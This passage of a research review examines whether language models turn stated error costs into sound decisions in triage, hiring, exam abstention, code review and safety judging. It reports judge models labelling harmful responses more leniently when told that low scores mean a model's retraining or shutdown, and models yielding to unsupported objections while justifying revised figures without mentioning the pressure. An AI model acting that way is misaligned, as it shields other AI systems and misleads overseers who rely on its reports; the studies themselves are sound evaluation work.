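Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed, both from the two larger models with the original wording. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers changed with the size of the number, regardless of which error it described. Qwen-2.5-32B passed with one sentence but changed its answers in the wrong direction with another that meant the same thing. When the stated seriousness of a missed diagnosis rose from twofold to 20-fold, the odds of HIGH fell for all but two of the 768 women.

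Even where models passed, the practical effects were modest. In the two larger models, prompts in which misses were worse and prompts in which false alarms were worse produced separate but nearby groups of operating points. Doubling a patient's odds changes the verdict only if those odds were already near even.

The researchers also tried adding a hint, "when uncertain, err towards high" or "low," to match the stated costs. The hint spread the operating points more widely, but the different ratios still weren't clearly separated within each group. So the hint could change which way a model leaned, but the ratio had little effect on how far. At least with a weak model, an employer who wants a cautious screener might do better with a plain instruction like this than with a number, but would have no control over how cautious the screener is.

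The researchers used probes to test whether the model lost the information about costs while processing the prompt. A probe is a simple classifier that tests what information can be read from the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. The probes could identify the women who developed diabetes about as well as conventional prediction methods can. They could also tell perfectly, early in processing, whether the prompt had made misses or false alarms the worse error. This last result is less impressive than it looks, because the two kinds of prompt are worded differently and a probe can detect the wording directly.

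The more informative probe measured how the model's internal state changed as the stated number grew. If the model had combined the number with the type of error, raising the cost of a miss and raising the cost of a false alarm should have pushed that state in opposite directions. In Llama-3.1-70B, 68% to 94% of the change was common to both. This fits the behaviour in the table, but the researchers observed the internal states without altering them, so they can't say the overlap caused the wrong answers.

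### Penalties for wrong answers

A screener that marks a file "unsure" is abstaining, and the cost of errors should determine how often it abstains. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with exam questions in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a method they call RiskEval. The prompt gave one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and they varied the penalty up to 100 points. The model had to report its confidence with its answer.

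If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10, and not answering scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is at least 10/11, or 91%. At a 67% chance, the expected score for answering is 0.67 − 0.33 × 10, or about −2.6 points. With a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 99%.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, although their decisions should have changed with it. Their reported confidence rightly stayed the same.

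On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more, but its choice to answer or abstain matched its confidence only 26% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. The arithmetic problems are less informative because most models were at least about 98% confident and answering was often the right choice.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence for the first part of that claim. The models' reported confidence was far too high on that test. Even if the researchers had enforced the correct confidence threshold, all ten models would have scored worse under high penalties than if they had abstained on every question. The results on GPQA Diamond support the claim better. GPT-5-mini's confidence was fairly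 well calibrated on those questions, and enforcing the threshold would have raised its score from a substantial loss to just above zero.

The first version of the prompt did not tell the models to use their confidence, so the researchers added an instruction to use it and to abstain when not confident enough. This changed almost nothing. However, both versions contained the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words," which may have made the models more likely to answer. The researchers did not test the prompt without it.

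### Naming the option to abstain

Changing a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The prompt used a rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues had proposed to make models admit uncertainty. The rule states a required probability of being correct, such as 75%, and gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong answer and 0.75 points for abstaining. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain.

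With this rule alone, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," and the rate rose to 91%. Even without any rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Increasing the required probability from 50% to 90% should have raised abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

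| Prompt | Abstention when the rule requires 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule plus the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. Moon checked this with other models. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the required probability increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points.

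With the "I abstain" line, the models gave up on many questions for which they had a good enough answer. Abstaining on nearly everything would have made sense if they put their chance of being right below 50% on almost every question. To test this, Moon asked the models in a fresh chat whether their answers were true, corrected the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold in software. At 50%, this method kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right, whereas the models themselves had answered only 7% of the questions.

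The decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when the rule requires 50% should also decline it when the rule requires 90%. With the prompt that lacked the "I abstain" line, the models broke this pattern for at least one pair of thresholds on between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the model version. Some of these reversals may be noise.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the required probability did. With the requirement fixed at 75%, a version with point penalties led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Permission to reply "I don't know," with no threshold, led to 55%. Moon can't fully separate the effect of naming the option to abstain from that of restricting the reply to two forms. But asking only for a short reply lowered abstention, while the permission line raised it without restricting the form, so naming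 the option probably accounts for most of the increase.

The "unsure" option in the full hiring prompt is a line of this kind. Moon's results suggest that it could leave many files undecided whether losing a strong applicant is five times as bad as advancing a weak one or half as bad. If so, the employer can learn little from the number of undecided files about whether the model took the costs into account.

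Applying the threshold in software gives more control, but it requires data from cases like those being screened. When Moon corrected the probabilities using one set of trivia questions and applied the correction to a set on more obscure subjects, at the 75% requirement the method scored lower than abstaining on every question. A hospital that tunes a threshold on one clinic's patients could have the same problem at another clinic.

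### Why the results disagree

| Study | Choice | Statement of costs | Models | Response to larger costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Send to hospital or not | A cost for each error, with an instruction to minimize expected cost | Recent, from small to frontier, most with reasoning | Close to the stated ratio in many, weaker in Claude, little in small models without reasoning |
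| Liu and colleagues | HIGH or LOW risk | One sentence with a ratio | Older open models, no reasoning | Correct in 2 of 12 combinations |
| Wang and colleagues | Answer or abstain | Points for each outcome | Ten models from small to mid-sized or larger, some with reasoning | Almost none |
| Moon | Answer or abstain | A required probability and credit for abstaining | Small and mid-sized open models, mostly without reasoning | Almost none |

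Model strength explains part of the disagreement. In the diabetes study, only the larger models passed any test. Moon also describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the required probability rose. When it was 75% or 90%, however, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. So the flat results in small models shouldn't be generalized to all models.

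But model strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini was tested in both the triage experiment and RiskEval. With reasoning on, it followed the stated ratios closely when triaging patients, but it kept answering exam questions under penalties that gave answering a lower expected score than abstaining. The comparison would be clearer if Wang and colleagues had specified how much reasoning they allowed the model.

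Reasoning clearly helped in triage, where the same small models followed the ratio with reasoning on and ignored it with reasoning off. It isn't always necessary, though, since GPT-5.4 managed triage with almost none. It also wasn't enough in RiskEval, where DeepSeek-V3.2 went against its own stated confidence most of the time under high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, with or without reasoning. The diabetes study can't show whether reasoning helps, because none of its models reasoned.

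Another possibility is that choosing between two verdicts is easier for a model than withholding one. "Yes" and "no" are ordinary answers to a question about a patient, while abstaining goes against training that rewards models for giving answers. The pattern across the recent models fits this explanation, but no study gave the same models the same cases both as a choice between "yes" and "no" and as a choice between answering and abstaining.

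In an additional test, Moon showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it to choose a letter for "give the answer" or "abstain." The 12 small model versions still barely responded to the probability of being correct required for answering. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more. Yet when they answered questions in the usual way, raising the requirement from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points. Apparently they could compare two numbers in the prompt but didn't do so when they had to estimate one of them themselves. Moon supplied the probability and changed the reply format at the same time, so either change could explain the difference.

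The form of the cost statement seems a less likely explanation. A penalty of 10 points against a reward of one sets the same kind of threshold as a cost ratio. The triage prompt assigned numbers to outcomes, much like a scoring rule, and its results held up when the researchers stated a probability threshold instead. Stating plain ratios, however, mostly failed in the diabetes study. The triage prompt also included an instruction to minimize expected cost and the remark about training in decision analysis. No experiment here removed those sentences, so they may be responsible for some of the success.

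The data therefore rule out model strength or reasoning as the only cause, but can't separate the effect of abstaining from the effect of the prompt's wording. A direct test would use GPT-5-mini at one reasoning level on the triage cases. Half of the prompts would allow only "yes" and "no," and the other half would also allow "unsure, a nurse will call." Each half would include prompts with and without the instruction to minimize expected cost.

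An employer or hospital doesn't have to wait for that experiment. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing a model at several stated priorities before using it, and Moon recommends reporting which cases a model abstains on as well as how many. An employer or hospital can easily do both with files that people have already judged. If the model makes the same decisions about résumés at a ratio of 1:1 as at 10:1, the sentence about costs isn't affecting them, and the employer should set the threshold some other way.

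## Experiments that measure whether stated costs distort the risk estimate

In triage, many recent models' decisions followed the stated costs, but their risk estimates may have changed too. To find out, researchers have to ask for the probability in prompts that describe the same case but state different costs. In the most direct test, which used code reviews, the stated costs changed the models' risk estimates, mostly in a direction that led to worse decisions.

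### The code-review test

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four language models review patches, or proposed code changes, for 360 reported issues in public Python projects. For each issue, they kept one machine-written patch that had passed an automatic test suite and one that had failed it, for a total of 720 patches. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 (run through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex). The models saw the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, but couldn't run anything. They gave 15,792 responses in total.

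Here, a positive is a faulty patch, which the reviewer flags by rejecting it. Accepting a faulty patch is therefore a false negative, and rejecting a working one is a false positive.

The main comparison used the 400 patches from 200 issues that the researchers had set aside for testing. In each prompt, they gave the model a base rate of 50%, the cost of each error and the resulting threshold, then asked it for the probability that the patch would fail and a decision. In the equal-cost version, both errors cost 1 and the reviewer should reject at a probability of 0.5 or more. In the high-cost version, accepting a faulty patch cost 10 and the threshold was about 0.091. The two versions differed only in the lines giving the cost and the threshold.

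Both versions also contained the same WARNING or CLEAR verdict from a monitor, another model called Gemini 3.5 Flash. The verdict was weak evidence because the monitor warned about 54.5% of the faulty test patches and 35% of the working ones.

The researchers also lowered the stated base rate from 50% to 10% to check that the reviewers responded to information that should change a probability. The average estimate fell by 9 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. A decrease was correct, but an average can't show whether each estimate fell by the right amount.

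### How far the estimates moved

On average, the two estimates for the same patch differed by 13.6 to 16.9 points, although the stated costs should not have affected them. The two estimates were identical for only 8.5% to 31% of patches.

Part of this is noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers therefore repeated identical prompts in 40 comparisons per reviewer and subtracted the resulting differences. They also calculated the average rise or fall in 160 controlled comparisons per reviewer.

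| Reviewer | Average difference, in points | Difference beyond repeated prompts (95% interval) | Average rise or fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) | −6.8 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) | +0.1 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) | −9.6 |

The figures in the first column therefore overstate the effect of the costs. The repeat test does not settle whether the costs changed DeepSeek's estimates, because its answers to identical prompts already differed by 15.4 points on average. But random differences should cancel out in the last column, where DeepSeek's average fall has an interval of 2.4 to 11.1 points. That interval excludes zero, so the costs probably affected DeepSeek's estimates too.

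DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 reported less danger when the prompt made a miss sound worse, the opposite of what one might expect. The printed threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.091, which may have lowered their estimates.

Mistral's results are the best evidence for this. When the monitor's verdict was CLEAR, Mistral output the printed threshold as the probability of failure in 37 of 80 cases, but it never output that number for the same cases in the equal-cost version. With a cost ratio of 20:1 and a printed threshold of about 0.048, it output the new threshold in 18 of 40 cases. It always rejected these patches, because the prompt's rule was to reject when the two numbers were equal. Software that rounded one of the numbers slightly differently could have approved them.

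Mistral may have copied the number, used it as a starting point for its estimate, or decided to reject and then reported a probability to match. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Grok and GPT-5.5 never reported either threshold in these cases, so copying can't explain their changes.

The estimates also became less accurate. Kudum and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every patch scores 0.25. The four reviewers scored between 0.232 and 0.262 with equal costs and between 0.268 and 0.308 with the high cost, so in the high-cost version all four did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

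In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues found that average reported confidence stayed flat as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Their finding may be compatible with these results, because an average can stay flat while individual estimates move in both directions. Grok's average rose by only 0.1 points, although its estimates for individual patches changed more than they did when the same prompt was repeated.

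### What the changed estimates cost

Each issue has one faulty patch and one working patch, so the loss per issue under the high-cost rule is

> 10 × (share of faulty patches accepted) + 1 × (share of working patches rejected)

A perfect reviewer loses nothing. A reviewer that rejects everything loses 1 per issue, because it turns down every working patch. Accepting everything costs 10. The researchers calculated this loss for the models' own decisions, and again after letting software apply the 0.091 threshold to the models' probabilities:

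| Reviewer | Model's own decisions, high-cost prompt | Software rule, probabilities from high-cost prompt | Software rule, probabilities from equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

All four models did worse than a rule that rejects every patch without reading it. GPT-5.5 did worst, with a loss of 3.740. This means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the faulty patches, although its prompt had stated that this mistake would be penalized more heavily.

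Having software apply the threshold to the models' own probabilities reduced their losses only a little. GPT-5.5's loss, for example, fell from 3.740 to 3.530. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 had already followed the threshold in 88% to 98% of their decisions, and DeepSeek in 74%. When the software instead applied the same threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, GPT-5.5's loss fell to 1.080. GPT-5.5's original loss was 2.74 units higher than the loss from rejecting everything. The change in its probabilities accounted for 2.45 of those units, and not following the threshold accounted for 0.21.

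An average change of a few points can cause this much loss because the loss depends on where the changes happen. According to a proposition in *Bellman Language Models* (2026), an error in a probability causes no loss unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. If a faulty patch's estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the reviewer still rejects it. If it falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the reviewer accepts it, and a rise from 0.45 to 0.60 for some other patch doesn't make up for that. Grok could therefore lose more even though its average estimate hardly moved.

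The equal-cost probabilities did better because they led to the rejection of almost every patch. Grok's led to no approvals, DeepSeek's to seven out of 400, Mistral's to nine and GPT-5.5's to six. The losses imply that three of DeepSeek's seven approved patches were faulty, as were one of Mistral's nine and two of GPT-5.5's six. At a cost ratio of 10:1, approving patches is better than rejecting them all only if more than ten working patches are approved for each faulty one, and none of the models achieved that.

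The equal-cost prompt is not neutral either. It includes a threshold of 0.5, which may have raised estimates away from 0.091, just as the other prompt may have lowered them.

### Asking for the risk without the costs

Kudum and colleagues also tested a setup in which they did not tell the reviewer the costs. The reviewer receives only the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, and estimates the probability of failure. A formula fitted on 160 other issues then corrects this estimate and combines it with the monitor's score, and ordinary software applies the threshold.

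With equal costs, this pipeline accepted 57.5% to 67.5% of the patches, and its loss per issue was between 0.690 and 0.850. That was 0.073 lower on average than the same method without the monitor. Compared with the single prompt that asked for everything at once, only DeepSeek improved much; its loss fell from 0.965 to 0.800. The other three models' losses changed by 0.015 or less, and two of them rose. Separating the steps seems to matter much less when both errors are equally bad.

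At 10:1, the pipeline rejected every patch because the scores weren't good enough to bring any patch's probability of failure below 0.091. It therefore lost exactly 1 per issue. This avoided the heavy losses of the single prompt, but so would rejecting every patch without using a model.

This limit depends partly on the pool. Half of its patches fail by design, which is useful for comparing prompts but unlike most real projects. If only 10% failed, each patch's odds of failing would be nine times lower on the same evidence. A patch with a 0.45 probability of failing in the test would then have a probability of about 0.083, and the software would accept it. So a real project might get some approvals at 10:1, but how many of them would be sound can't be determined from this study.

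In a related test, the researchers told the reviewers how reliable the monitor's verdict was and asked them to revise their probabilities. They compared the revised probabilities with those from software that multiplied the odds by the correct factor. The software's probabilities were more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and stated reliability.

The design's main weakness is that the cost and the threshold changed together. An employer who writes only "losing a strong applicant is five times as bad" gives the model no probability to copy, and might see less distortion. The patches also all came from one model, and the test suites were an imperfect measure of whether they were correct. For at least one issue, the tests rejected a solution that its description allowed.

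### Training models to keep their estimates

An experiment with smaller models suggests that risk estimates can be distorted even without a printed threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, which are small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines when it can't send its data elsewhere. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets, about students who might drop out, machines that might fail and customers who might default on a payment.

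The researchers first asked the model for a probability five times, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a fresh chat, they gave it the same facts along with a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and a choice. The cost ratios ran from 1:10 to 10:1, and each appeared in eight wordings, including an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet and an abstract ratio. No prompt stated the threshold.

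The researchers measured how much the estimates would vary by chance and removed that variation. For models that answered without reasoning first, the estimates still shifted by about 16 to 24 points when the prompt asked for a decision. Between a quarter and a half of these models' decisions also contradicted the probability given in the same reply. Because only one of the two prompts asked for a decision, this comparison can't show whether the costs moved the estimates or whether asking for any decision would have done so. In the code-review test, both prompts asked for a decision.

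The researchers then trained the models on examples of the right behaviour. In one example, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for intervening is 0.091. If the model had put the student's risk of dropping out at 0.30 before seeing the costs, the training answer repeated 0.30 and chose to intervene. The researchers never used the true outcome as a target, because they wanted the model to act on its own estimate.

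Training on short answers reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points, and the estimates remained fairly stable even when the costs were worded in a new way. Shifts were two to three times as large on subjects that were absent from training as on familiar ones.

Decisions showed the opposite pattern. The models applied the costs about as well to new subjects as to familiar ones, but had difficulty with new wordings. When the researchers left a class of wordings out of training, such as the two that involved a bet or a contract, models trained on short answers still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions on that class.

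Training on worked calculations gave better results on familiar wordings, where the three strongest models gave contradictory answers less than 2% of the time. On unfamiliar classes of wording, three of the six models did worse after this training than they had without it when instructed to reason step by step. An organisation that trains a screener this way should therefore keep using the wordings it trained on.

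The researchers also tested prompts that replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Without both costs, a model can't choose sensibly and should say what is missing. A screener with a bare prompt is in the same situation. Before training, the models, when answering directly, correctly identified whether anything was missing, and what, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time, and the smallest Gemma model did so 85% of the time.

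A single model trained both to check whether the costs were given and to make the decision became worse at deciding, so the researchers split the work between two models. The first checked for the costs and passed complete cases to the second, which had been trained only to decide. This pair was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six model types, handling 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

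"Correctly" here means consistently with the model's own risk estimate. A model that puts a failing machine's risk at 0.02 will learn to leave it running and be scored as correct. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used problems with known answers to train models towards accurate probabilities, good decisions or both. Training on probabilities alone improved the probabilities but didn't necessarily improve the decisions, while training on decisions alone improved only the decisions. A hospital that shows doctors the percentage as well as the verdict would therefore need to train for both. The gains from training for both depended on asking questions in the same format as in training.

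### Whether stronger models need this

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some reason to expect less trouble from stronger models. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case.

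Four of the questions stated that a false negative was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as costly as a false positive, which implies thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Four others gave those thresholds directly, and four offered bets with equivalent payoffs. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single underlying probability for each case from a model's answers. They then worked out the probability at which the model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions.

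Of the three models used as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest and came closer to the instructed thresholds than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. Its results were similar whether the question mentioned costs, a threshold or a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action that was worded differently.

This is good evidence that a strong model can turn stated costs into suitable decisions, but weaker evidence that the costs don't change its risk estimate. The method assumes that each case has one underlying probability across all 16 questions, so any change in the estimate caused by a cost statement would have looked like a different threshold.

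Sun and colleagues tested one of the code reviewers, GPT-5.5, on artificial problems in which the prompt listed past cases and the model could calculate the probability from them. With medium reasoning, the setting that Kudum and colleagues also used, it made no costly errors on the simpler problems at any threshold. In the code review, however, it lost more than any other model. A likely reason is that the model can't calculate the probability from a patch, so other numbers in the prompt can influence its estimate more. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

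Results from strong models support asking for the probability separately. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the best models' answers to one plain question about probability predicted their other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical diagnosis, where stated probabilities often left out something that affected the models' decisions, but the omission was small for the strongest models.

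### Setting the threshold outside the model

If a model gives a probability without seeing the costs, someone has to choose the threshold at which the software acts, as people already do in some literature screening. A model that only answers "yes" or "no" can also supply a score if its operator can read the probabilities it assigns to the two words. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) describes this method for medical images. Taking the more likely word is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, which was often a poor choice. The researchers found a better threshold using images that they kept separate from the final test.

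The threshold has to suit each model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, compared four models' résumé scores, from 0 to 100, with their yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. The cutoff that best matched a model's own decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the models. A cutoff of 60 would therefore be stricter than one model's decisions and more lenient than another's.

The cost formula can also work badly on uncorrected scores. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) covers software that either acts automatically or sends a case to a person. A wrong automatic action costs as much as ten reviews, so the software should act only when it is at least 90% confident. With Jev, a well-calibrated model, that threshold cost 0.248 reviews per case, close to the 0.234 of the best threshold found by trial. With Laya, a badly calibrated model, it cost 0.99, barely less than the 1 review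 per case of having a person review everything. A standard correction to Laya's probabilities reduced this to 0.79. When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, Laya's cost was 3.04 before the correction and 1.28 after it, both higher than the cost of reviewing everything.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested ways to choose a threshold when no person is available to handle uncertain cases. Most of their models return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The tasks included blocking harmful messages, detecting attempts to hijack a model through its input, and discarding irrelevant documents. The user sets a risk budget instead of a cost ratio. The budget is the largest acceptable share of positive cases among those that the screener classifies as negative. With a budget of 5%, at most one in 20 of the messages that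 a harmful-message filter lets through may be harmful.

Unlike a cost threshold, which applies to each case, a budget limits the average risk across all dropped cases. A screener can therefore stay within a 10% budget while dropping some cases with a 30% risk, if most of the others are safe.

The experiment compared three rules on 47 combinations of model and dataset, each with six risk budgets from 5% to 50%, for 282 settings in total. The simplest rule sets the threshold equal to the budget, which is safe if the scores are perfectly calibrated. The second picks the most useful threshold that stayed within the budget on cases with known answers. The third, Learn Then Test, also uses known cases, but accepts a threshold only when the results would be unlikely if the true risk were over the budget. It allows a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a threshold.

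| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk, out of 282 | Budget exceeded on new cases | Average excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equals the budget | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Best threshold on known cases | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

Picking the best threshold on known cases exceeded the budget most often, but usually by little. This is expected because the rule picks a threshold that brings the risk close to the limit on those cases, so chance puts the risk on the next set over the limit about half the time. Setting the threshold equal to the budget led to much larger errors. In one setting with a 15% budget, 60.9% of the messages that the screener let through were harmful. On another dataset, the same rule was too strict. Jev let through 68.7% of the harmless messages under that rule, while Learn Then Test found a threshold that let through 96.8%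 and still kept the risk within 15%.

In 129 of the 282 settings, Learn Then Test found no threshold that it could certify, so the software had to block or keep everything. With a budget of 5%, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations. Two causes are weak scores and too few known cases. Even if a screener makes no mistakes on the known cases, the test needs at least 45 dropped cases to certify a 5% budget. A hospital that wants at most 1% of the patients it sends home to be emergencies would need at least 230 patients below the threshold, with no emergencies among them.

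## Experiments that say who reviews the verdict or what follows from it

Employers are more likely to tell a model what happens after its verdict, for example that a recruiter will read the results or that a rejected applicant can't reapply, than to write a cost ratio into the prompt. The model then has to work out how much each error matters. Researchers have tested several sentences of this kind, and some changed the verdicts in a direction that the sentence didn't justify. No published experiment appears to have tested the simplest one, "a person will review your choice."

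### The missing test of human review

In theory, a sentence telling a screener that a person will review its decisions can make it more lenient or stricter, depending on which files the person checks. The sentence can also favour candidates whose quality is uncertain. Testing this requires prompts that differ only in that sentence, but the role prompts that Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o differed in more than the role.

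Many prompts don't mention review. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of how an audit's design affects its result, uses the same template for hiring, lending and urgent care. The template begins "Below is an application under review" and asks for a 1 or a 0, without saying whether anyone will check the answer. Chappidi and colleagues point out that most prompts that use a model as a judge ask it for a final decision or prediction, even in systems where a person is supposed to decide.

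The closest test, in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), used other models as the additional reviewers. A model checking suspicious software changes blocked 24 of 59 when it worked alone and 18 of 60 when it was part of a chain of reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

Researchers could run the missing experiment by adding one sentence to a template like the one above and giving every version the same files, base rate and costs. Suppose they use the costs from the earlier hiring example, which were 50 for a bad hire, 1 for a wasted interview and 10 for a lost strong applicant:

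| Added sentence | Best threshold for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| "Your decision is final." | 0.83 |
| "A recruiter will interview everyone you pass." | 0.09, if interviews reveal every weak applicant |
| "A recruiter will reread every file you drop." | Above 0.83 |
| "A person will review your choice." | Unclear, because the sentence doesn't say which files |
| "The applications arrived last week." | The model's default |

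A model that becomes more lenient after both recruiter sentences is reacting to the mention of a person rather than to what the person does. The researchers should also ask for the probability in every version, in case the promise of an interview makes applicants seem stronger to the model. If each version gets different files, detecting a change in the pass rate from 41% to 30% takes about 300 files per version. Using the same files in every version should reduce that number.

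The sentence about last week is necessary because even irrelevant text can change an answer. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) sent models a message that disagreed with their estimate. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as a note that a team meeting had moved to Thursday, made the models change their estimates less. The effect appeared in all 12 model settings and was statistically significant in seven.

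### When a reviewer objects

Wang's main experiment tests what happens after a reviewer has read the model's answer. The model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.9 to $2 million. The model then received a message saying that somebody considered its estimate too high or too low and asking it to reconsider, with no further information.

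The 12 settings paired current models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, with different reasoning levels. In nine settings, an objection from the partner in charge of the audit changed the estimates significantly more than a neutral request to confirm them did. Objections from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in seven. On a scale where the gap between management's figure and the audit team's is 100 points, the partner's objection moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates 24 points more than the neutral request did. The difference was about 5 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1 point for GPT-6 Astra, which is within the noise.

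The models treated the client differently. When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet did not lower it in any trial.

The GPT-6 models and Opus rarely changed their estimates except towards the more cautious figure. Sonnet, Claude Haiku 5.5 and both settings of Gemma 4 changed theirs in either direction, depending on what the reviewer wanted.

A recruiter who tells a screening model "I think you were too strict with this one" may therefore get it to agree without giving it a reason. The written record may not show this, because most of the revised answers justified the new figure from the case materials without mentioning the objection. Wang suggests instructing the model to treat an unsupported objection as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested this.

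The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment can measure how far the estimates moved but not whether they got worse. It also can't show whether a model that expects a review gives a different first answer.

### Telling a judge what happens to the model it judges

A prompt can also describe how a verdict will affect the party being judged. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Over Content* with judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. They collected 1,520 responses and kept them fixed. The responses were plainly safe, borderline harmful, overtly harmful, or refusals to answer. Most came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of requests used in safety testing, and the rest from MT-Bench, a set of general questions.

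Three judges labelled each response SAFE or UNSAFE under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The basic prompt read "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a note headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT." One note said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, and another said that they would be shut down permanently. The third said that models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

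Here a positive case is a harmful response, which the judge flags as UNSAFE. The notes should not affect the label, because the label describes the response. But if a judge treats the label as a decision, the threat of a shutdown makes a false positive worse, which gives the judge some reason to flag less. The deployment note gives it a reason to flag more, since millions of people would use a harmful model that it let through.

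The largest change that Gupta and colleagues highlight was in the wrong direction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B labelled 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench responses UNSAFE with the basic prompt but only 23.3% with the deployment note, a drop of about 15 of the 150 responses. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models avoid conflict whenever a prompt mentions high stakes of any kind.

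The detailed results make the effect look less general. This table averages the changes over the four types of response, in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning fewer UNSAFE labels:

| Judge and collection | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, HarmBench | −3.9 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | −3.4 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
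| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, WildGuard | −1.3 | −1.5 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | −1.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

All three judges became more lenient on HarmBench, but only DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient on WildGuard after every note. The judge with the largest change became stricter on all four types of WildGuard response when given the deployment note. The average change on borderline responses was −5.9 points in HarmBench and −1.3 points in WildGuard.

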